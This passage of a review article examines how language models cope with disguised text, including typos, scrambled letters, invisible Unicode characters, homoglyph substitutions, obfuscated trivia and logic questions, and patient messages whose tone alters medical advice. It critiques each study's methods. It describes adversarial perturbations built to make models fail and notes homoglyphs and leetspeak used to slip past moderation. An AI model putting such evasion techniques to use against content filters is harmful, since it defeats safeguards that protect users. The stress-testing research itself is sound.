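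But the extra attention also seems to help. When the researchers made the model pay less attention to unusual tokens, accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points more. They also restored what the typos had changed, one part at a time, and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring the original attention pattern while leaving the typos in place lowered accuracy further, by 41% of the original loss. Restoring the original tokens recovered 56% of the loss, and restoring both recovered 71%. The experiments used only 100 questions per model and the results varied widely between models, but they are consistent with each other, because a model has to attend to "por" and "blem" to work out that they mean "problem".

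The amount of attention typos divert doesn't predict the loss of accuracy either. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos diverted less attention on GSM8K than on the reading test but lowered accuracy several times as much. A passage usually repeats or implies the information that a typo obscures, while an arithmetic problem may give each quantity only once.

### Scrambled words

People can read words with scrambled letters if the first and last letters stay in place, though with some difficulty. Researchers call this typoglycemia, and a popular internet text wrongly credits the finding to Cambridge University. Many language models can also read such words, and two studies from 2025 help explain how.

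Chenxi Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, compared the contributions of a word's letters and of its context. They took words of at least ten letters and scrambled part of the inside, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. They also replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores. Then they compared the model's internal state at the last piece of the scrambled word with its state for the intact word:

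reconstruction score = cosine similarity of the two states

A score of 1 means the two states point in the same direction. In three Llama models, the score started near zero and rose through the layers. Words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled ended close to 1, but fully scrambled words reached only about 0.5, so the models recovered them only in part.

Removing the context made almost no difference, even for badly scrambled words, whereas people rely on context more when the letters are hard to make out. The measurement may understate how much context helps a model, because it stops at the scrambled word, and a model can still combine that word with the rest of the sentence at later positions. Long words also need less context, because few other words share their letters.

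Chenxi Wang and colleagues also found attention heads that concentrate on the pieces of a scrambled word. In the smallest model, which has a billion parameters, two heads in the first layer did this as soon as a word was scrambled, and three in the last layer concentrated on a word's pieces whether or not it was scrambled. The same heads remained active as the scrambling got worse, and more heads became active.

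This matches the account of word-building from earlier research, in which attention gathers a word's pieces at the last piece. It is weaker evidence that the heads cause the recovery, because the researchers observed the heads without disabling them. Some of the increase also comes from their measure, which adds up attention to every piece of the word, because an intact word here has one piece and a scrambled word has several.

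Few words can be mistaken for another when their inner letters are scrambled, though "form" and "from" can, as can "except" and "expect". Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted these collisions in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. Of its 1,094,782 distinct words, only 1,372, or about 0.12%, collide with another. The figure is 1.27% if the first and last letters can move too.

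The colliding words are more common in actual text than that suggests, because a few of them, such as "from", are very frequent. By the study's counts, the colliding words occur about 2.5 million times in a corpus of roughly 100 million words, or about one word in 40.

Context usually shows which word the writer meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid the colliding words in their original sentences and had BERT, a 2018 language model, choose the candidate that fitted better. It chose correctly 96.58% of the time. A program that always chose the more common word might also have done well, since "from" is far more common than "form". The rest of each sentence was also spelled normally, unlike in a fully scrambled message.

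The two studies are compatible. The letters alone identify most scrambled words, and a reader needs the context mainly for the few that collide.

### Invisible characters

Someone who wants to stop a model from reading a text can alter it far more than typos or scrambling do. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes UCC-Inj, a method meant to discourage students from pasting online exam questions into a chatbot. It adds one to three invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark. It picks them at random from the 256 variation selectors, characters that normally tell software which form of a symbol to display. A student sees an ordinary question, but copying it also copies the invisible characters.

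Adding one invisible character per letter turns "the" from one token into six, half of them meaningless. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems each model solved. In thinking mode, a model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Clean | One per letter | Two per letter | Three per letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
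| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, non-thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The models all scored between 93% and 97% on clean text but differed enormously on noisy text. DeepSeek-Reasoner could read the triple-noise version most of the time and Llama 3.1 70B almost never, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would not show. Within a family, larger models did better. The results on 100 programming problems were similar. With three invisible characters per letter, DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell from 60.8 to 40.8, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 53.2 to 0.8 in thinking mode. As a defence against cheating, the method would therefore have stopped some of these models but only lowered the scores of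 others. A student could also remove the characters with a simple program before pasting the question.

Disguised text was harder to read when it was longer. Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background in front of the arithmetic problems. This made no difference when the text was clean, but with one invisible character per letter, the longest background cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy in thinking mode from 57.5% to 22.3%.

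Irregular noise was also harder than regular noise. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when every inserted character was the same, but only 2.2% when the characters came from the full set of 256. In thinking mode, it solved 57.5% when exactly one character was inserted after each letter, and 45.7% when the number varied randomly between zero, one and two, which still averages one.

The model did better on a Chinese translation of the problems. The researchers attribute this to a Chinese character carrying more information than an English letter. Chinese words are also often only one or two characters long, which may help because the noise breaks them into fewer parts.

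### Broken tokens and noise

The invisible characters break words into single letters and also fill the text with meaningless tokens. To measure the first effect alone, Zhuo and colleagues gave models the clean problems with every character as a separate token and nothing added.

Broken tokens alone lowered most models' scores only slightly. Qwen3-30B fell from 94.1% to 91.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B from 93.6% to 88.3%. Only small models had large drops, such as Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Adding one invisible character per letter increased Qwen3-30B's loss from less than 3 points to about 51, so nearly all of the harm came from the invisible characters.

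The models managed this even though they rarely encounter ordinary words split into letters. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) studied how the ability develops by splitting text in unusual ways without changing any characters, for example by giving the model "prob" and "able" instead of "probable". In OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the internal states for different splits of the same text grew more alike during training. They never became identical, and in the last layer they moved further apart.

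On a programming test, the model's success with unusual splits rose along with its success with normal ones, especially when its developers trained it to follow instructions. Jain and colleagues also found some problems that the model solved only with an unusual split. An unusual split evidently changes the model's computation, which occasionally leads to a better result but usually doesn't.

Broken tokens can do much more harm when they resemble unrelated words or word parts. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible "A" after each character instead of an invisible character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than with two "A"s per character. The tokenizer had merged many of the single "A"s with neighboring letters, which hid those letters inside real tokens unrelated to the original word. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, which kept the word's letters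 intact, one "A" was no longer worse than two.

### Explicit and implicit denoising

Denoising, or removing the noise, can be explicit, where the model writes out a clean copy of the question before solving it, or implicit, where its layers recover the meaning without a written copy.

Zhuo and colleagues checked how often Qwen3-30B explicitly denoised a question by rewriting it in its answer. They used non-thinking mode, where the answers still show the model's working. With one invisible character per letter, 67.3% of the answers included a rewritten question, though most rewrites contained errors. Llama 3.1 70B rewrote the question in only 5% of its answers.

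Qwen solved 93% of the problems that it rewrote correctly, 28% of those that it rewrote with errors, and 33% of those that it didn't rewrite. These figures don't prove that rewriting helps, because the questions that were easiest to read would also be the easiest to rewrite and solve.

Prompting the model to rewrite the text gives better evidence. When Qwen3-30B was told that the text contained meaningless characters and asked to remove them, its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0% in non-thinking mode and from 57.5% to 72.8% in thinking mode. With one worked example of a rewrite, its accuracy rose to 78.8%. In the paper's text, that last result appears to be for thinking mode, but the results table lists it under non-thinking mode, and the breakdown of non-thinking answers adds up to nearly the same figure. The same example raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%. Much of the original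 failure therefore came from not trying the right approach, which a person can correct with a sentence or two in the prompt.

A clean copy still doesn't reveal how the model produced it. One possibility is that it follows a rule such as "skip every second character". The researchers think implicit denoising is more likely, for three reasons:

- The model writes "the" as one token, not as "t", "h" and "e", even after an example that spells words out letter by letter.
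- Some attention heads concentrate on the real characters and largely ignore the invisible ones.
- The internal states for clean and noisy text grow less alike as the text gets longer. A fixed rule should work as well on the hundredth word as on the first.

This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. A model could follow a skipping rule internally and still write its result in normal tokens, and it could also lose its place in a long text. The two kinds of denoising probably work together. The layers have to recover most of the words before the model can write them down, and it can then reason with the normal tokens in the written copy.

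### Look-alike characters in homework problems

Homoglyphs can mislead a model with far fewer changes than UCC-Inj needs. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), which also aims to discourage cheating, first reports that ChatGPT and Gemini could still answer a well-known textbook question after the researchers had replaced nearly all of its characters and made it hard for people to read. The models had probably seen the question many times in training and could fill in the damaged parts from memory.

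The researchers used this tendency to induce errors. They took a standard question, whether the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is irrational, and changed it to be about the product of 7x and y. They then replaced the "7" with a look-alike that the models couldn't identify when asked about it directly. ChatGPT dropped the unfamiliar symbol and proved the result for x and y, as in the usual version. In another question, the researchers changed an 8-gallon jug to a 6-gallon one and used a look-alike for the "6". Gemini answered as though the jug still held 8 gallons.

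Researchers tested 69 text-only questions from a discrete mathematics course and eventually got both chatbots to answer every one incorrectly. On average, this took fewer than two attempts per question and about three altered characters.

That doesn't mean homoglyphs make these models fail 100% of the time, because the researchers chose characters that the models had already failed to recognise and kept trying until they got a wrong answer, up to 12 times for one question. In at least one case they altered no characters, so the rewording alone seems to have been enough. The paper doesn't name the model versions. The result for 7x follows immediately from the result for x, because seven times a nonzero rational number is also a nonzero rational number, so that answer was less wrong than it looks.

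Replacing more characters sometimes did less harm. In a sum of fractions, Alexander and colleagues replaced all four "1"s with a look-alike "7". ChatGPT read the symbol as π every time, so it could treat it as a common factor and still work out the sum. When they replaced only one, ChatGPT responded that some symbols hadn't displayed properly, then guessed that the sum was the textbook version and solved that instead. As with the typos in arithmetic problems, the model could repair what the rest of the text implied but went wrong on a number that appeared only once.

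People also use homoglyphs and leetspeak to get words past moderation systems, where a missed word matters more than a wrong sum.

### Models stored at lower precision

Many people run models compressed by quantization, which might make them worse at understanding damaged text. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16, which shrinks Qwen3-8B from about 15 gigabytes to about 4.

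*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) tested quantized Llama 3 models on general-knowledge questions altered in 15 ways, including typos, leetspeak and added emojis. The 4-bit versions of the 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to the original's accuracy. Versions with 2 or 3 bits were generally worse, although one 3-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model roughly matched its 4-bit counterpart. For a given amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits answered more of the altered questions correctly than a smaller one at 16 bits.

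The paper also concludes that quantization makes models more robust. That conclusion depends mainly on a measure of whether a model is less certain when it is wrong. This measure is useful, but a model can improve on it without understanding the text any better. Larger models did worse on it even though they answered more questions correctly.

The study also gives little information about any particular disguise. Its results for models of different sizes average all 15 changes, and its "slang" change only inserts expressions such as "lol" into a normal question. It supports the narrower conclusion that moderate compression causes little additional trouble with messy text.

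### Ciphers that took hours to solve

Ciphers are the extreme case of disguised text, since nobody can read them without the key. In late 2026, general-purpose models became very good at solving them. An October AFP story in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, reported that people had used such models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had cracked most of his list since mid-September.

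The best-known case is a coded letter from 1809 to Auguste de Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. Carter Church, an AI engineer who knew very little about codebreaking, gave GPT-6 Astra a low-resolution scan of the letter. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the text contains about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. Common letters of the alphabet have several signs each, so finding the most frequent sign doesn't reveal the most frequent letter.

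The model transcribed the signs and searched the web. It found a table that gave the meanings of 33 signs, which accounted for about a third of the text. Nobody had connected this table with the letter before. The model then worked out the rest. Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) adds that this involved building a computer program to test solutions. The model ran for about six hours, and Church's part took a few evenings.

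GPT-6 Astra can solve the cipher, even though a slightly older model loses accuracy over a few typos. It may well handle typos and invisible characters better than the models in the studies above, but no published test seems to measure this. Its success with the cipher doesn't show that it does, because solving a cipher differs from reading a message in several ways.

The model was told that the text was a cipher, so it tried to decode it. Someone who disguises a digit in a message gives no such warning. The warning made a large difference for Qwen3-30B, which solved far more problems when the prompt mentioned the meaningless characters.

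The model could also check whether it had succeeded. Church told Live Science that a wrong key had essentially no chance of producing coherent text that fitted the history, so a solver can try keys one after another and discard those that produce nonsense. This check is less useful for a misread message, which often still makes sense. Gemini's solution for an 8-gallon jug was coherent, and nothing in it showed that the question was about a 6-gallon jug.

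A long cipher also contains more clues than a homework problem with a single homoglyph. Each sign keeps its meaning throughout the cipher, so a correct guess helps everywhere that sign appears. Tomokiyo told AFP, whose story The Straits Times carried, that the ciphers still unsolved are hard because there is less relevant material to help AI solve them.

Finally, a list of solved ciphers doesn't show how often a model fails. Solving one cipher in three after hours of work would make a model a remarkable codebreaker, but misreading even one message in a hundred would make it a poor choice for handling medical requests, where it has a few seconds and nobody checks its reading. To measure reliability, a tester would give the model many short messages with no warning that some were altered, allow one quick answer to each, and count the mistakes.

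## Plain questions asked in roundabout, cluttered or informal ways

A question can be hard to find even when every word in it is standard and correctly spelled. Take "What time does the pharmacy close?" A writer can hide it in at least four ways:

- Indirect reference: "When does the shop that fills my prescriptions lock its doors?"
- Misleading alternatives: "The supermarket closes at eight and the gym at nine, so which is it for the pharmacy?"
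- Irrelevant detail: "My sister, who moved here in March and hates driving, wants to know when the pharmacy closes."
- Nested logic: "From what time would it be wrong to say that the pharmacy isn't closed?"

To understand a roundabout, cluttered or informal question, the reader has to work out what the writer is referring to, which parts matter, and how the parts fit together. These questions don't require the special knowledge that idioms do, or break words into strange tokens as typos do.

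### The telephone question in four versions

In *ObfusQAte*, Ghosh, Borah and colleagues (2025) tested the first three of these on trivia questions. One of their plain questions is "Who invented the telephone?", and the answer remains Alexander Graham Bell in all three reworded versions. The version with indirect names asks for the "ingenious person" who made it possible to "converse audibly" over long distances. The distractor version adds the year 1876 and names Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla as competitors. The overloaded version keeps the year and Edison, and adds that the invention may have taken place in Europe.

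The full set has 1,024 questions, made up of 256 plain ones and three altered versions of each. Most of the plain questions come from TriviaQA, an established trivia collection. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the altered versions, and seven undergraduates checked and corrected them. Five models answered the whole set. These are their scores when the prompt gave no worked examples:

| Model | Plain | Indirect names | Distractors | Overloaded context |
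| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 67.97% | 46.48% | 25.78% | 30.08% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.91% | 36.72% | 26.17% | 35.16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.69% | 43.14% | 29.80% | 32.55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.27% | 44.92% | 32.03% | 36.72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.81% | 31.64% | 23.05% | 23.44% |

Distractors lower GPT-4o's accuracy by 42.19 points from 67.97%, a relative drop of about 62%. Gemini got most of the altered questions wrong, even though it had written them.

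The distractor and overloaded versions also contain indirect names, so their drops include the effect of those names. Indirect names alone lowered GPT-4o's score by about 21 points, and adding distractors lowered it by about another 21.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, showed much the same pattern on a sample of 100 questions. Their exact scores are puzzling, because a model can't get 71.25% of 100 questions right. The researchers may have averaged several runs, but they don't say so.

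Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on plain questions from 67.97% to 84.38%, but raised its score on questions with distractors only from 25.78% to 32.42%. Distractors still cut its score by about 62% in relative terms, and the drop grew from about 42 to 52 percentage points. Across the five models, the prompt improved scores on the altered questions by an average of 5.4 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 17.58 points on indirect names, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 1.73.

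This is a doubtful measure of the effect of reasoning. The prompt also told the model to strip out irrelevant details and red herrings, which warned it that the question might be disguised. It then told the model to give only the final answer, without showing any reasoning. A model such as GPT-4o reasons step by step in the text it writes, so this instruction probably removed most of the benefit. A better test would let the models write out a plain version of the question first.

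### Did the altered questions still ask the same thing?

Some of the drop comes from faulty questions. Ghosh and colleagues use "What is the capital of Australia?" to show how their annotators kept the answer the same in every version. But in the distractor version, the capital is called "X" and the question is whether X has more people than one city or rivals another. The sensible answer is "no, it's smaller", but the answer key still lists "Canberra".

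The overloaded version of a question about who wrote the novel *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes* wrongly describes Anita Loos as the author's contemporary. Loos is the author, so anyone who believes the question has to rule out the right answer. GPT-4o answered "Evelyn Waugh" and was marked wrong. An overloaded question about the largest planet also asks, at the end, whether the planet is mostly solid rock, so a complete answer has two parts, but the answer key has only one.

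These faults follow from the instructions given to Gemini. Ghosh and colleagues describe overloaded context as irrelevant but true information, but their prompt told Gemini to include incorrect facts that seem plausible. A model that gets such a question wrong may have been misled by the false information rather than unable to find the question. Other alterations made a question easier. The version of "What is Bruce Willis' real first name?" with indirect names includes the hint that the name sounds like "Walter", which is the answer.

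The printed examples are too few to show how common such faults are. Two annotators checked the questions and agreed closely (an agreement score of 0.862 out of 1), but the Canberra question still passed. The finding that models do worse on altered questions is believable, since all seven did worse on every kind. The size of the drop is much less certain, especially for distractors and overloaded context.

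The marking adds more uncertainty. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. In their own example, "Pope, and his relative" is wrong if the key has "Pope". A long, elaborate question may well lead to a longer answer, in which case exact matching would penalise the altered versions more than the plain ones. In one example, a small model answered "A Mandarin duck" where the key had "Duck".

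The altered questions are also much longer. Plain questions average 11.6 tokens, those with indirect names 41.9, those with distractors 62.3, and overloaded ones 116.1. Length alone can't explain the scores, because all seven models did worse with distractors than with overloaded context, which is nearly twice as long. Adding harmless filler to the plain questions would have isolated the effect of length. Zhuo and colleagues did something similar with arithmetic problems and found that irrelevant background made no difference when the characters were unaltered.

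The study gives no human scores. The annotators compared each altered question with the original and its answer, which is much easier than answering it without seeing either. Many people who know that Canberra is Australia's capital would struggle with the version that uses indirect names, which describes Australia as a Commonwealth realm that marked the new millennium with a sporting event held every four years. To solve it, a person has to remember that Sydney hosted the Olympics in 2000. Questions with indirect names can therefore test knowledge of extra facts as well as comprehension.

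### Nested logic

Nested logic needs no extra facts, because everything the reader needs is in the sentence. Suppose a friend tells you, "Ana or Ben has the key." A more tangled friend might put it this way: "It is false that Ana lacks the key and Ben lacks it." The two sentences mean the same thing, as you can check by going through every possible case:

| Ana has a key | Ben has a key | "Ana or Ben has the key" | "Ana lacks it and Ben lacks it" | "It is false that Ana lacks it and Ben lacks it" |
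| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | True | False | True |
| Yes | No | True | False | True |
| No | Yes | True | False | True |
| No | No | False | True | False |

The third and fifth columns are identical. In logic, "P or Q" is equivalent to "not (not P and not Q)", where "or" allows both to be true. A reader who overlooks "it is false that" will take the sentence to mean what the fourth column shows, that nobody has the key.

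Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, used rules like this one to build a test of 1,108 questions. It has four parts:

- Formal logic (272 questions): the model decides whether a conclusion follows from statements that the researchers have rewritten with at least four such rules each.
- Family relations (300 questions): a plain term such as "father" becomes a chain such as "great-grandfather's only grandson". There is a milder and a harder level.
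- Number series (284 questions): planet names or long computer codes stand in for numbers, and the model has to find the missing term.
- Directions (252 questions): a walking route gains detours that cancel out.

The scores below are for prompts without examples. GPT-5 and o4-mini are reasoning models from 2025, and GPT-4o is an older model that answers without a separate reasoning stage.

| Task | GPT-5, plain | GPT-5, altered | o4-mini, plain | o4-mini, altered | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, altered |
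| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal logic | 98% | 56% | 92% | 68% | 86% | 74% |
| Family relations, milder | 52% | 46% | 69% | 59% | 57% | 37% |
| Family relations, harder | 52% | 45% | 69% | 41% | 57% | 27% |
| Number series | 77% | 60% | 60% | 57% | 24% | 4% |
| Directions | 64% | 44% | 62% | 45% | 29% | 14% |

GPT-5's relative drop in score averages 27% across the four tasks. With a prompt to reason step by step, the drop shrinks to 18.7%, partly because GPT-5 did worse on the plain questions. On formal logic, its score on the plain questions fell from 98% to 82% with this prompt, while its score on the altered questions rose only from 56% to 61%.

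### Misreading or extra work?

A model can fail an altered question because it misread a sentence, or because it understood every sentence but made a mistake in the longer calculation. The directions task mostly involves the longer calculation. In one question, a person walks 5 km north and 3 km east. In the altered version, the person walks 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north, and ends up in the same place. Each step is still easy to understand. But even if a model misreads nothing, if it handles each step correctly 95% of the time, it will complete two steps without a mistake about 90% of the time and six steps only about 74% of the time.

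The number series has even less to do with roundabout wording. The prompt supplies a table in which the Sun stands for 0, Mercury for 1 and so on, so "Jupiter Mercury Saturn" is 516. The model has to decode the numbers before looking for the pattern, which is closer to solving a simple cipher. Only the formal logic and family relations tasks require a model to untangle difficult wording.

A tester could separate misreading from faulty reasoning by asking the model to restate each sentence in plain words before solving the problem. The model misread the sentence if the restatement is wrong, and its reasoning failed if the restatement is right but the answer is wrong. For directions, a fair comparison would be a plainly worded route that also has six steps.

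### When the rewrite changes the logic

GPT-5's score on formal logic fell from 98% to 56% when the questions were altered, and guessing on these true-or-false questions would score around 50%. GPT-4o scored 74% on the same altered questions, although GPT-5 was much better on the plain ones. One possible explanation is that some rewrites changed the meaning, so a careful reader would reach an answer that doesn't match the key, while a reader who only picked up the general idea would be marked right.

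The paper's own examples give this explanation some support. Borah and colleagues print one altered question from each task that GPT-5 got wrong, with the model's reasoning. In three of the four, the rewrite seems to be at fault:

- In the logic question, the original states that any game selling more than a million copies enters the Top 10. The rewrite makes a million sales a "necessity" for a game not to be excluded, so a game might sell a million and still miss the list. GPT-5 pointed this out and lost the mark.
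- In the family question, a boy is "the son of only son of my grandfather", which makes him the speaker's brother. The rewrite replaces "grandfather" with a phrase that means "father". The boy is now the son of the father's only son, so if the speaker is male, the boy is his own son. GPT-5 answered "son", and the key has "brother".
- In the directions question, two people originally set off in opposite directions. The rewrite leaves this out. GPT-5 assumed that they set off together and got a different distance.

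GPT-5 made a real error on the number series. It worked out that the missing term was 31 but then gave the term that would follow the end of the series.

To check for such problems, the researchers used a theorem-proving program to confirm that the logical formulas were equivalent. But the models read English translations of the formulas, which can be wrong even when the formulas are correct. Two computer science students also reviewed the questions. However, the rules for family relations were themselves flawed. One turns "son" into "father's grandson", which could also be a nephew. Another turns "brother" into "sister-in-law's husband", who may not be a blood relative.

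This study does include human scores. Two people averaged up to 99% on both plain and altered questions, which suggests that people can easily understand the wording. But two people is a very small sample, and the paper doesn't report how long they had or whether they had seen the originals. A score of 99% would also be hard to reach if the answer key had many errors like those above, so either such errors are rare or the two people knew what the questions were supposed to mean.

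Exact-match scoring affects this test too. The expected answer to one directions question is "5.83 km away, North-East", and a model that writes "5.83 km north-east" would apparently be marked wrong. This may be why GPT-5 scored only 64% on plainly worded directions questions and 52% on plainly worded family-relations questions. It scored 72% and 73% when the prompt included a few examples, which also show the expected format.

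Some of the printed scores look like copying mistakes. GPT-4o mini has the same six scores on number series as GPT-4o. On formal logic, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each have identical plain and altered scores under all three kinds of prompt. These rows don't affect the figures for GPT-5, but they are a reason to treat the averages for smaller models with caution.

Both studies also examined whether memorisation explains the drops, using a method that estimates from a model's word-by-word confidence whether a text was in its training data. A score of 50% is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, rewording trivia questions lowered the score from about 50% to about 40%, but rewording family puzzles raised it to as much as 82%. Borah and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on memory when the wording is obscure. That is unlikely, because the rewritten puzzles almost certainly didn't exist when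 the model was trained. A simpler explanation is that the puzzles repeat stock phrases such as "great-grandfather's only grandson", which soon become easy for a model to predict.

The evidence that nested logic confuses recent models is therefore weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. GPT-4o's drop from 57% to 27% on family relations is probably too large for faulty questions to explain entirely. The formal logic questions need checking before anyone relies on GPT-5's 42-point drop on them.

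### Irrelevant detail in medical questions

People seeking medical help often include irrelevant details. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) tested the effect of such details by adding distracting statements to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Some statements used a medical word in an everyday sense, such as a mention that someone's star sign is Cancer. Others mentioned an unrelated health condition. The additions lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%. Neither letting models look up relevant documents nor training them further on medical text fixed the problem, and both sometimes made it worse.

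The largest drop was 17.9%, so a typical one was smaller. The fall in accuracy doesn't establish the study's conclusion that language models lack the logical mechanisms to tell relevant from irrelevant information, since the models still ignored the distraction in most cases.

### Same symptoms, different advice

A patient's message calls for a judgement, unlike an exam question, which has a correct answer. If two patients report the same symptoms but one sounds more dramatic, a model could understand both messages and still give the patients different advice.

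*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on about 200 patient questions, altered in nine ways. Some questions were about cancer treatment, and others came from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. One patient writes, "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs over the past few days." The "colourful" version opens with "Oh god" and asks whether the rash is "really" a side effect. The "uncertain" version adds "I think", "perhaps" and "maybe". The other seven alterations changed or removed the patient's gender, added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put everything in capitals or lower case.

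Four models, including GPT-4 and one trained for medicine, wrote replies. A smaller model then extracted three pieces of advice from each: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. Models sometimes give different advice when they get the same message twice, so the researchers measured this ordinary variation and subtracted it. What remained was the change due to the alteration:

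| Alteration | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colourful language | 12.93 points | 5.42 points | 6.88 points |
| Uncertain language | 9.78 points | 1.84 points | 1.49 points |
| Typing errors | 7.01 points | 3.14 points | 0.88 points |
| All capitals | 5.43 points | 2.08 points | 1.04 points |

Colourful language changed the advice about managing at home in roughly 13 more cases out of 100 than chance variation did. The paper's average for all nine alterations was 7.31 points.

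These changes went in both directions, but more of them reduced the recommended care. On average, the alterations raised the rate at which models switched to recommending care at home by 4.55 points. Where doctors' answers were available for comparison, 4.12 points were mistakes. Overall accuracy hardly changed because other errors disappeared, so a hospital that checked only average accuracy would have missed the problem.

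MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* wrongly describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home. That figure is how often the advice changed in either direction, and suggestions to manage at home rose by closer to 5 points. The article also describes colourful language as including slang, but the instructions specified only exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really", so the study doesn't show how models respond to patients who use slang.

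It also doesn't clearly show that conversation makes the problem worse, though both the paper and the article suggest it does. In a separate experiment on diagnosing written cases, the alterations lowered accuracy by 7.5 points when the model read a case description and by 7.6 points when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns. That experiment left out colourful and uncertain language.

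The ranking of the alterations is also less certain than it looks. When the researchers repeated the patient-message test with the models' randomness turned off, changing the patient's gender had the largest effect, and colourful language had a much smaller one. But the table of these results must contain an error, because it gives a change rate of 24% for unaltered messages, which the accompanying text assumes to be zero.

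### Doctors reading the same messages

Tone might be useful evidence, since a patient who writes "Oh god" may be in more distress, and a doctor might reasonably respond to that. Calling the models' behaviour a fault requires knowing how doctors react to the same messages.

A follow-up paper, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared four models with 36 medical students. The students' advice appeared more stable than the models' when the tone or gender changed. However, the comparison used mutual information, which measures how well the advice on the original message predicts the advice on the altered one. This is misleading when a model nearly always gives the same answer. A model that told every patient not to manage at home would never change its advice, but its mutual information would be zero. The models in this study almost never recommended managing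 at home, so they were bound to score low however stable they were.

When GPT-4 turned a written case into a conversation and then summarised it, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often, while the models' advice stayed about the same. The summaries may have left out important details.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues ran a better comparison in September 2026 (*Sense and Sensitivity*), with ten qualified physicians and five models. The correct advice was whatever a majority of three physicians chose after reading the original message. GPT-4o agreed with this advice 91.7% of the time on the original messages, slightly more than the individual physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy dropped by 10.11 points when the messages used colourful language. This language was milder than in the first study, with only an occasional "really" or "very".

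The paper's tables imply that the physicians' accuracy also fell, from about 89% on the original patient-written messages to about 84% on the versions with colourful language. Part of that fall is artificial, because each physician's reading of the original counted towards the majority that defined the correct answer, giving them an advantage they didn't have on the altered messages.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the change. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1 32B. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, lost only 1.3 points, but it had the lowest accuracy to begin with. The physicians' average barely changed, largely because of how the cases were chosen. The models' losses suggest that tone and gender affect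 models even when they don't affect a group of doctors.

The effect of hesitant wording is unpredictable. When a patient's message about stomach pain after a spicy lunch was reworded to sound more hesitant, all five models switched from recommending no test to recommending one. When a cancer patient's message about pain on swallowing was also made more hesitant, four of the five stopped recommending a visit and a test. The physicians' advice stayed the same in both cases. The second rewrite also softened the symptom slightly, from "difficulty swallowing" to "some difficulty swallowing", so the facts weren't quite identical.

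The studies also differ on which way models tend to err. In the first, models recommended less care when messages were altered. In the 2026 study, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altering the messages generally increased such recommendations. The first study extracted advice from free-form replies, while the later one required a yes or no. Most of the models were also different. Either difference could explain the reversal.

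The 2026 study tested older models, namely GPT-4o from 2024 and four open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. No published test seems to have repeated the experiment with current leading models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it isn't known whether a patient's tone still changes the advice these models give.

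## Coded language written to escape automated moderation

Platforms run automated moderation, software that hides, masks or removes posts that seem to break the rules. Some users try to get past it with algospeak, wording that they want people to understand but the software not to flag. On TikTok, for example, "unalive" can stand for "kill" or "suicide".

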